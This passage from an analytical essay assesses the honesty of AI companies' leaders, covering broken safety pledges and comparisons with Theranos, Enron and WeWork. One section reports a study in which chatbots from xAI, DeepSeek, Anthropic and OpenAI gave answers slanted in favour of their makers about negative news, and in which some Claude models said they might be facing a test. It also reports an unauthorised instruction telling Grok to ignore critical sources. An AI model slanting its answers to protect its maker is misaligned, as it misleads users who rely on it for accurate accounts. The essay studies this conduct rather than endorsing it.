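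Kaplan's argument is reasonable, but competitors were also racing in 2023, and a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company. People who joined or backed Anthropic because of this promise can fairly say that the company broke it. Anthropic can reply that the policy always allowed for revision, and that it announced the change and gave its reasons. That openness counts in its favour, and there is no public evidence that its leaders were insincere in 2023.

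Anthropic had made a less conspicuous change earlier, in May 2025. Days before releasing a model that required stronger protection against theft, it narrowed its definition of the thieves it had to guard against, leaving out some employees with access to its systems. It listed the change in the policy's published history, but few customers read such histories, so the disclosure was not very candid.

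In an essay in late 2025, the AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin argued that Anthropic was untrustworthy unless its governance changed. He wrote that Amodei had often said in private that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and that it later did. Anthropic has argued publicly since 2023 that it needs to work with the most advanced models to study their dangers. The private statements Samin describes would conflict with that position if they were promises but not if they were plans, and outsiders can't tell which they were without a record of Amodei's words.

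Samin also cited Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote in June 2025 that the fines in a proposed New York AI safety law seemed to pose a real risk to smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, the state senator behind the bill, objected that he had designed it not to apply to them. It covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. The bill's text shows that Clark's warning was wrong, or at least misleading, but not whether he misread the bill or meant to mislead.

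Anthropic also had agreements restricting criticism. In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, whose theory of purchased reputation is discussed above, said the company had asked some departing employees to sign them and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, confirmed that some severance agreements had contained such terms. He said Anthropic had never used them to threaten shares people had already earned, was removing them, and would let anyone who had signed speak freely. Its terms were milder than OpenAI's, but both companies changed course only around the time outsiders were asking questions.

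### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Like Anthropic, Google gave up a commitment openly.

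Sixty British parliamentarians have also accused Google of breaking a promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google joined other developers in promising governments that they would be open about how they tested their most advanced models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish its first safety report on the model until about three weeks later. Google responded to the accusation by saying it was meeting its commitments, and had earlier explained that the March version was experimental. Since ordinary users already had the model, it is hard to see why calling it experimental should have delayed the report.

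Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in July 2024 that he was committed to open-source AI, meaning that anyone could download Meta's models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released this way. He had probably changed his plans. Three months before the first statement, he had told an interviewer that Meta would not release a model openly if doing so became irresponsible. Meta's misleading entry on the LMArena leaderboard is better evidence about the company's candour.

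Some of the worst evidence about Meta concerns its goodwill rather than its honesty. In August 2025 Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and removed those passages. Someone had approved the rule, though doing so didn't require lying.

At the trial, Musk portrayed himself as a leading advocate of AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He tried and failed to keep xAI's own safety record out of the case, as Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported. xAI had published a draft safety policy in February 2025 and promised a revised one within three months, but took six. In July it released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, which it published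 the following month. xAI broke these promises or kept them late, but it did eventually publish both documents.

Musk's complaint about OpenAI's non-profit mission also seems inconsistent with the history of his own company, xAI. It began as a benefit corporation, a business that commits to serving the public as well as its shareholders. CNBC reported that xAI had given up that status by May 2024 without announcing it, and that one of Musk's lawyers still described it as a benefit corporation in court a year later. The lawyer may not have known about the change. In testimony that bears on Musk's goodwill, Achiam recalled warning him in 2018 that racing to build human-level AI would be unsafe, and said Musk called him a "jackass".

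### Do chatbots play down their makers' controversies?

People increasingly ask chatbots about the news, including news about the companies that made them. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether the answers favour those companies. Finke and Casper collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI developers and asked 21 models, three from each developer, 25 kinds of question about them, such as whether a story was accurate or how it reflected on the company's chief executive. Other AI models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was to the company, without being told which model had written it. Finke and Casper had registered their hypotheses and main method in advance, so they could not pick a more striking test after seeing the results.

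A simple average would be misleading, because some scandals are worse than others and some models give every company more favorable scores. For example, with scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1, a model might average 0.60 on stories about its own maker, while other companies' models average 0.45 on the same stories, a gap of 0.15. If the model also scores every other company 0.05 higher than the other models do, its partiality toward its maker is the remaining 0.10. The researchers used a statistical model to make this kind of correction for all the stories, questions and judges at once.

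| Developer | Partiality towards itself | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The results for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI are very unlikely to be due to chance. For the other three, Finke and Casper found no evidence of partiality. The figure for xAI equals about 0.6 of a point on the original five-point scale, and OpenAI's about 0.14. A user reading one answer would be very unlikely to notice a difference as small as OpenAI's.

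When asked how a user should respond to a report that it had consulted Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza, Grok recommended no change and praised xAI's transparency. This example was chosen because it was unusually favourable, so it isn't typical.

For each of the four developers whose models showed partiality, the newest model showed the least. Developers may be fixing the problem, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models wrote that they might be facing a test, usually because a story described events after their training data ended. The results for DeepSeek and Alibaba rest on relatively few stories.

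The study can't show why the models behave this way. A developer might train its model to protect the company deliberately or by accident, for instance by including employees' cheerful internal messages in the training data. Finke and Casper also suggest that a model might develop the tendency on its own. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should not privilege the company's interests when helping users, but should be cautious about actions of its own that could damage the company's reputation. The researchers think these two instructions may conflict.

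One case offers firmer evidence of deliberate interference at xAI. In February 2025 users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, confirmed this and said that an employee had added the instruction without permission and the company had removed it. The incident doesn't explain the partiality of models xAI released a year later or show that Musk ordered any interference.

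Asking more than one company's chatbot and then reading the sources would help someone judge whether Musk or Altman is honest. A competitor's chatbot isn't necessarily neutral, since a model that is unusually harsh about its maker's rivals would get the same partiality score as one that is unusually kind about its maker.

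## The argument that an AI company resembles Theranos or Enron

For several years critics have compared OpenAI, Nvidia and other AI companies with Theranos and Enron. The comparison often works as an argument from resemblance, which means inferring that a company is deceptive because it looks like one that was. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The fraudulent company had certain features.
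2. This AI company has the same features.
3. Those features were marks of the deception.
4. So the AI company's leaders are probably deceiving us.

A similarity to Theranos can be evidence of deception if the shared feature was part of how Theranos deceived people. Theranos hid its use of commercial analysers, so a company that hides its equipment in the same way deserves suspicion. Elizabeth Holmes and Steve Jobs both wore black polo necks, but the clothes had nothing to do with her deception, so this similarity is no reason to think Jobs's computers were fake. A feature can also count if deceptive companies have it more often than honest ones, although most of the signs that researchers have measured are weak. People who use the argument tend to concentrate on the second premise, by listing similarities, and to leave the third unstated.

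### A product that customers can try

In the autumn of 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of OpenAI, considered whether the company was more like Theranos or WeWork, which took long leases on office buildings and rented out desks for short periods. He thought WeWork was the closer comparison, mainly because OpenAI "has consistently shipped products" that customers could try.

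That reason has held up well. Marcus pointed out that GPT-5 and the video generator Sora had not yet arrived. OpenAI released Sora that December and GPT-5 the following August, and its latest model is GPT-6.2. Several early testers disliked GPT-6.2, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). One of them "genuinely hated" parts of it, though he admired how well it operated a computer. Outsiders can write such reviews only because they can use the product, whereas a Theranos customer could not have reviewed the Edison.

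A graph from an OpenAI employee made Marcus reconsider the comparison with Theranos. It showed AI progress rising steeply into the future, with real dates on the horizontal axis but no label on the vertical axis. The step from GPT-4 to o1, OpenAI's newest model at the time, was about three times as tall as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Marcus knew of no measure that would justify this. He was right to complain, but the graph is closer to exaggeration than to what Theranos did. Theranos reported that its syphilis test detected 95% of infected samples, which anyone with the laboratory's data could have shown to be false. The graph contained no figure to check, although a hurried reader might have mistaken the curve for real data.

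Tyler Shultz, who helped expose Theranos, raised a narrower worry in October 2026, saying that investors find it hard to tell a new technology from a "ChatGPT wrapper", a product that passes its customers' requests to somebody else's model (Constantin, 2026, *Theranos whistleblower says AI lab NDAs are ‘likely illegal’*). Wrappers are legitimate products, but a start-up that told investors it had built its own model while sending every request to OpenAI would be doing much the same as Theranos did with other makers' analysers. An investor could ask to see the product run on a computer with no internet connection. If it still worked, it wouldn't be relying on OpenAI, though the start-up might have downloaded a free model and put its own name on it.

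Shultz's worry fits small start-ups better than it fits OpenAI, whose model is the one the others would be borrowing.

### Overvalued or dishonest

Marcus preferred a comparison with WeWork, which was about price. A company can be worth far less than investors paid for it without anyone having lied to them. Investors valued WeWork at $47 billion in January 2019. That August, the prospectus for its planned share sale revealed enormous losses, and WeWork withdrew the sale within weeks. It went bankrupt in 2023. Morris, in *OpenAI is Just WeWork With Extra Steps*, blames the collapse mainly on a story, told to investors for years, that didn't match the real revenue figures. Prosecutors never charged WeWork's founder, Adam Neumann, with fraud.

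In *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?*, published in October, Marcus (2026) extended the comparison to all the leading AI developers. He cited price wars, the growing risk of lawsuits, and a $20 billion cut in OpenAI's revenue forecast, and noted that Anthropic had still not published its prospectus. Anthropic published it thirteen days later and listed its shares in November. On December 4 they were trading 45% above their offer price. Publishing a prospectus had ruined WeWork's share sale, but it did not ruin Anthropic's. Share prices can be badly wrong, as Enron's was, but this result is evidence against predictions of a repeat of WeWork.

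OpenAI looks more like WeWork than it did in 2024. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was on track to burn about $27 billion in 2026 and did not expect positive cash flow until 2030. By December the forecast for the year was $45 billion, according to Forlini. The company was also struggling to raise $20 billion, even after lowering its target valuation and the amount it was asking for, and it had put off its listing until 2027. But a person familiar with its finances told *Fortune* that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash or easy to sell, it would last nearly three years at the rate forecast for 2026, whereas WeWork was weeks from running out of money in the autumn of 2019.

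These figures don't show whether Sam Altman is honest, but it is easy to confuse the two questions. The consultant Said Kaymakci did so in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), an opinion article published after GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. He argued that AI language models had reached a plateau, and that if Altman had known this while promising human-level AI, his promises came close to securities fraud. He also compared the scrutiny OpenAI faced to the scrutiny that brought down Theranos.

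That argument depends almost entirely on its "if." Kaymakci had evidence that a product was worse than its advertising, which is common, but none about what Altman believed when he made the promises. The technology also hadn't plateaued. Fifteen months later a mathematician used another company's language model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If investigators had charged Altman in 2025 with concealing the technology's limits, they would have had to prove that he knew of those limits, which didn't exist.

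### Structures and deals that look like Enron's

Benjamin Riley, who runs a think tank on AI and has compared OpenAI with Enron, saw first-hand how one bank treated Enron. In the summer of 2000 he worked at JP Morgan, which asked his team to value New Power, the electricity retailer whose shares later sank one of the Raptors. Futurism reports that he found New Power had no customers, no revenue and no clear idea of its costs. The team advised that the only reason to invest was Enron's "sterling reputation", but senior bankers were appalled that anyone would criticise Enron, and invested tens of millions of dollars.

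Riley's story shows how investors can rely on a partner's good name instead of analyzing a company themselves. It would apply to an investor who bought OpenAI's shares because Microsoft owned some. But it fits OpenAI itself less well than he suggests, because OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and tens of billions of dollars in annual sales, which an analyst can use to judge whether the company is worth its price.

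Riley also listed features that OpenAI and Enron had in common, including a convoluted structure, ever grander predictions, departing executives and rules that stopped former employees from talking. "All the signs are there," he wrote. Some of the list is out of date. OpenAI dropped its old exit terms in 2024 and simplified its structure in October 2025, so that a charitable foundation now controls a for-profit company. Critics still object to the arrangement. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page, all but two of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who are supposed to put the mission ahead of profit are also responsible for the profit. That is a conflict of interest, but anyone can see it by comparing the two lists of directors, whereas Enron's shareholders could not have found the guarantee in Chewco that way.

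Riley's worry about silenced employees is still relevant. In October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about safety researchers it had fired, and Shultz called the confidentiality agreements at AI developers overbearing and probably illegal. The agreements are a reason to ask what those researchers would say, but outsiders can't infer the answer from the agreements alone.

Most of the features on Riley's list can also be found in honest companies. A foundation also controls Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug maker whose insulin is effective. Bill Gates's goal of putting a computer on every desk sounded grandiose in the 1970s. A dozen senior executives left Moderna in the years before it made its COVID-19 vaccine.

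The political scientist Dave Karpf was more interested in OpenAI's deals. In *It's Giving Enron*, he separates three stories about the stock market crash that began in 2000: start-ups such as Pets.com had almost no business behind their share prices, telecoms companies laid far more cable than anyone needed, and Enron falsified its accounts. The division is helpful because an investor would look at sales in the first case, demand in the second, and contracts and side promises in the third. Karpf saw all three in AI, but thought the latest deals had made the Enron story the best match.

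He had two deals in mind. One was Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI, which later shrank to $30 billion. In the other, OpenAI would buy $78 billion of chips from AMD, Nvidia's competitor, and receive 10% of AMD. OpenAI can buy the shares for a cent each, but only in stages, as it installs the chips and AMD's share price reaches agreed targets. AMD announced these terms on the day of the deal.

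Karpf predicted that people would write books about investors who thought two companies had created $200 billion of value by passing $100 billion back and forth, when the real effect was zero. He was right that no net cash moves in a perfectly circular deal. But afterward the chip maker owns shares and the developer owns chips, so the effect is zero only if both are worthless. People who think the shares are overpriced have good reason to worry about such deals, but their worry is then about the share price.

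Karpf conceded that the deals were not necessarily accounting fraud, but added that in 2000 it wasn't clear that Enron was a fraud either. He is right about Enron. Jim Chanos and Bethany McLean both doubted its share price without knowing about its secret arrangements. But the same point could be made about Nike or Novo Nordisk, which nobody has caught in a fraud either. Because it applies equally well to every company, it isn't evidence about OpenAI.

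### Coincidences

Some resemblances have nothing to do with deception. *The Parallels Between Nvidia and Enron Are Starting to Get Downright Bizarre* (Landymore, 2026) begins with Nvidia replacing Enron in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at the end of 2001. Enron was going bankrupt, so some company had to take its place.

Landymore also draws a parallel with Kenneth Lay's return as Enron's chief executive. Lay took over again in August 2001, when Jeffrey Skilling suddenly resigned, and hundreds of employees stood to applaud him. Lay had stayed on as chairman while Skilling was chief executive, so his return differs from that of a chief executive who is forced out and then reinstated. Employees' enthusiasm for a returning leader is also not particular to Enron, since Apple's employees were pleased when Steve Jobs returned in 1997.

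Landymore acknowledged most of this, calling the parallels circumstantial and writing that what Enron did and what Nvidia is accused of doing are "very different". He also wrote that the parallels will look prescient if Nvidia ever collapses spectacularly. He is probably right, which is a good reason to distrust them. If Nvidia collapsed because demand for chips fell, people would remember the applause and the stock index, although neither contributed to the collapse.

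Callaway Climate Insights made a similar comparison using a more respectable feature. It noted that Enron, the telecoms company WorldCom and the bank Lehman Brothers all had charismatic chief executives who talked investors past growing accounting problems, and asked, "Sound familiar?" The description is familiar partly because boards like to hire charismatic people, so accounting problems are a more useful point of comparison.

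### A small chance of a scandal

Comparisons with individual fraudsters can be harder to judge, because the person making them may have inside knowledge. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* quoted a senior Microsoft executive who saw "a small but real chance" that people would eventually remember Altman as a fraudster on the scale of Bernie Madoff or Sam Bankman-Fried. Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report* repeated the remark. Microsoft has worked closely with OpenAI since 2019, so the executive may well know things that outsiders don't. The executive also accused Altman of misrepresenting agreements and going back on them, an accusation that could be checked against documents.

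The executive said there was a small chance that history would remember Altman as a fraudster like Madoff. If "small" means 3%, the executive thought it 97% likely that history would not remember him that way. People who repeat the remark tend to mention Madoff without the probability.

Madoff sent clients statements for trades he had never made, which an investigator could have discovered by asking the clearing house that settles trades. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, let his trading firm spend customers' deposits, which an audit of the deposits would have shown. OpenAI doesn't hold its customers' savings, and its investors buy shares expecting it to spend the money, mostly on computing. Altman could still deceive them about the company's finances or prospects, but that would be a different deception, which neither check would uncover.

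The post *a tale of two sams*, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2024, made the plainest argument from resemblance. It held that the evidence against Altman was at least as compelling as the evidence against Bankman-Fried before FTX collapsed in November 2022. That may be true, but the public evidence against Bankman-Fried was thin before the collapse, and an equally strong case could be made against many honest founders. He was convicted on evidence that came later, namely the missing deposits and the testimony of his colleagues.

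The post's list of complaints also mixes different kinds of faults. Altman's dispute with his board concerns his honesty. Training models on other people's writing without permission, or taking large risks in a race to build powerful AI, may be wrong even if he does it openly.

### Lessons that accuse nobody

Some writers compare AI companies to Enron without claiming that anyone in AI is lying. Winecoff (2024), in *What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron*, asked how a company's culture lets problems grow. Enron's 1998 annual report listed respect and integrity among its values, and she warned that AI companies' published principles would be just as empty unless somebody turned them into specific duties. She wanted companies to protect internal critics and count work on risk toward bonuses and promotions. She also wanted auditors to stay independent of the companies they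 audit, unlike Andersen's staff, who had celebrated birthdays at Enron's offices and gone on holiday with its employees.

This use of Enron doesn't depend on the third premise or the conclusion. An auditor who is too friendly with a client will miss honest mistakes as well as lies, so the advice is good even if the client is honest. Her warning about "audit washing", where a company hires a firm that won't examine it closely, applies to the auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire by the end of December 2026.

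Winecoff also argued that a risk team needs the authority to change things. Enron's history supports this, since Vincent Kaminski's research group objected to the Rhythms hedge and the company went ahead anyway. She is less convincing when she blames the company's shared faith in free markets and its retreats with dangerous sports. Plenty of honest companies hire people who think alike, and one example isn't enough to show that this causes fraud.

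### Clearing a company too quickly

The comparison can also mislead in a company's favour. Nvidia had good grounds for denying, in its memo of November 2025, that it hid debt as Enron did. A year later, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on Nvidia* (2026) announced that the state was investigating whether Nvidia's chips or confidential information had reached China and whether the company had misled investors. According to Ma's *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO* (2026), the SEC is also investigating Nvidia's disclosures.

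The memo on Enron has no bearing on these questions, because a company can have clean accounts and still mislead people about where its products go. An investor who concluded from the memo that Nvidia's other disclosures must also be sound was relying on the same comparison, but treating Nvidia's difference from Enron as evidence in its favor. So far the investigations are also weak evidence against Nvidia. Mollman (2026), in *Nvidia hit with California subpoena over Jensen Huang scandal*, stressed that the subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing and that nothing made public had established that Nvidia's technology was improperly transferred.

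Marcus's good reason for rejecting the Theranos comparison can be stretched in the same way. OpenAI's products work, so its claims about capability aren't like Holmes's, but this doesn't extend to what its leaders say about safety. According to Gizmodo, *The New Yorker* reported that Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved GPT-4, and that a director who asked for the paperwork found this was misleading. Altman disputes his critics' general picture of him as dishonest. Whether or not he misled the board, GPT-4 was an impressive model, and millions of people could use it every day without learning anything about what the panel had approved.

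### A comparison that could turn out wrong

A critic who compares an AI company to Theranos or Enron should state which claim is in doubt, how the earlier company made a similar claim misleading, and what result would prove the suspicion wrong. OpenAI's revenue is a good example because the result should be known within about a year.

*The Wall Street Journal*, citing anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Forlini notes that this is roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own target. OpenAI declined to tell *Fortune* how it calculates the figure. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) says that the figure combines income from current subscriptions with a projection, based on recent data, of how much customers will use OpenAI's products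 over the year.

Part of the revenue figure is therefore an estimate of the future, made by the company that benefits from a high one. Enron's mark-to-market profits had the same weakness. For example, a hypothetical developer earns $30 billion a year from subscriptions and collected $1 billion last month from customers who pay by use. If it assumes that their use stays level, they add $12 billion a year, for a total of $42 billion. If it assumes growth of 5% a month, they add $16.7 billion and the total rises to nearly $47 billion, even though the developer has sold nothing more.

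Enron put its estimates into its official accounts as profit, but nobody has reported that OpenAI does this with annualised revenue. So the suspicion should only be that the figure investors hear is well above what OpenAI is earning.

If OpenAI's revenue were running at $50 billion a year, it would take in about $12.5 billion in the last quarter of 2026. Anyone can compare that number with the audited accounts OpenAI publishes for its listing, if they show revenue for that quarter or for both the full year and its first nine months, since the difference is the last quarter. Both numbers must count sales through partners the same way, either gross or net.

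If the accounts show about $12 billion or $13 billion, the suspicion was wrong, and people who held it should say so. If they show $8 billion, the annualised figure was misleading but not necessarily a lie, since customers might have cut back sharply in December. The next step would be to find out what OpenAI told investors about its method, and whether the people who prepared the projection already knew that use was falling. The same check works for Anthropic, which is now a listed company and must publish its revenue every quarter.
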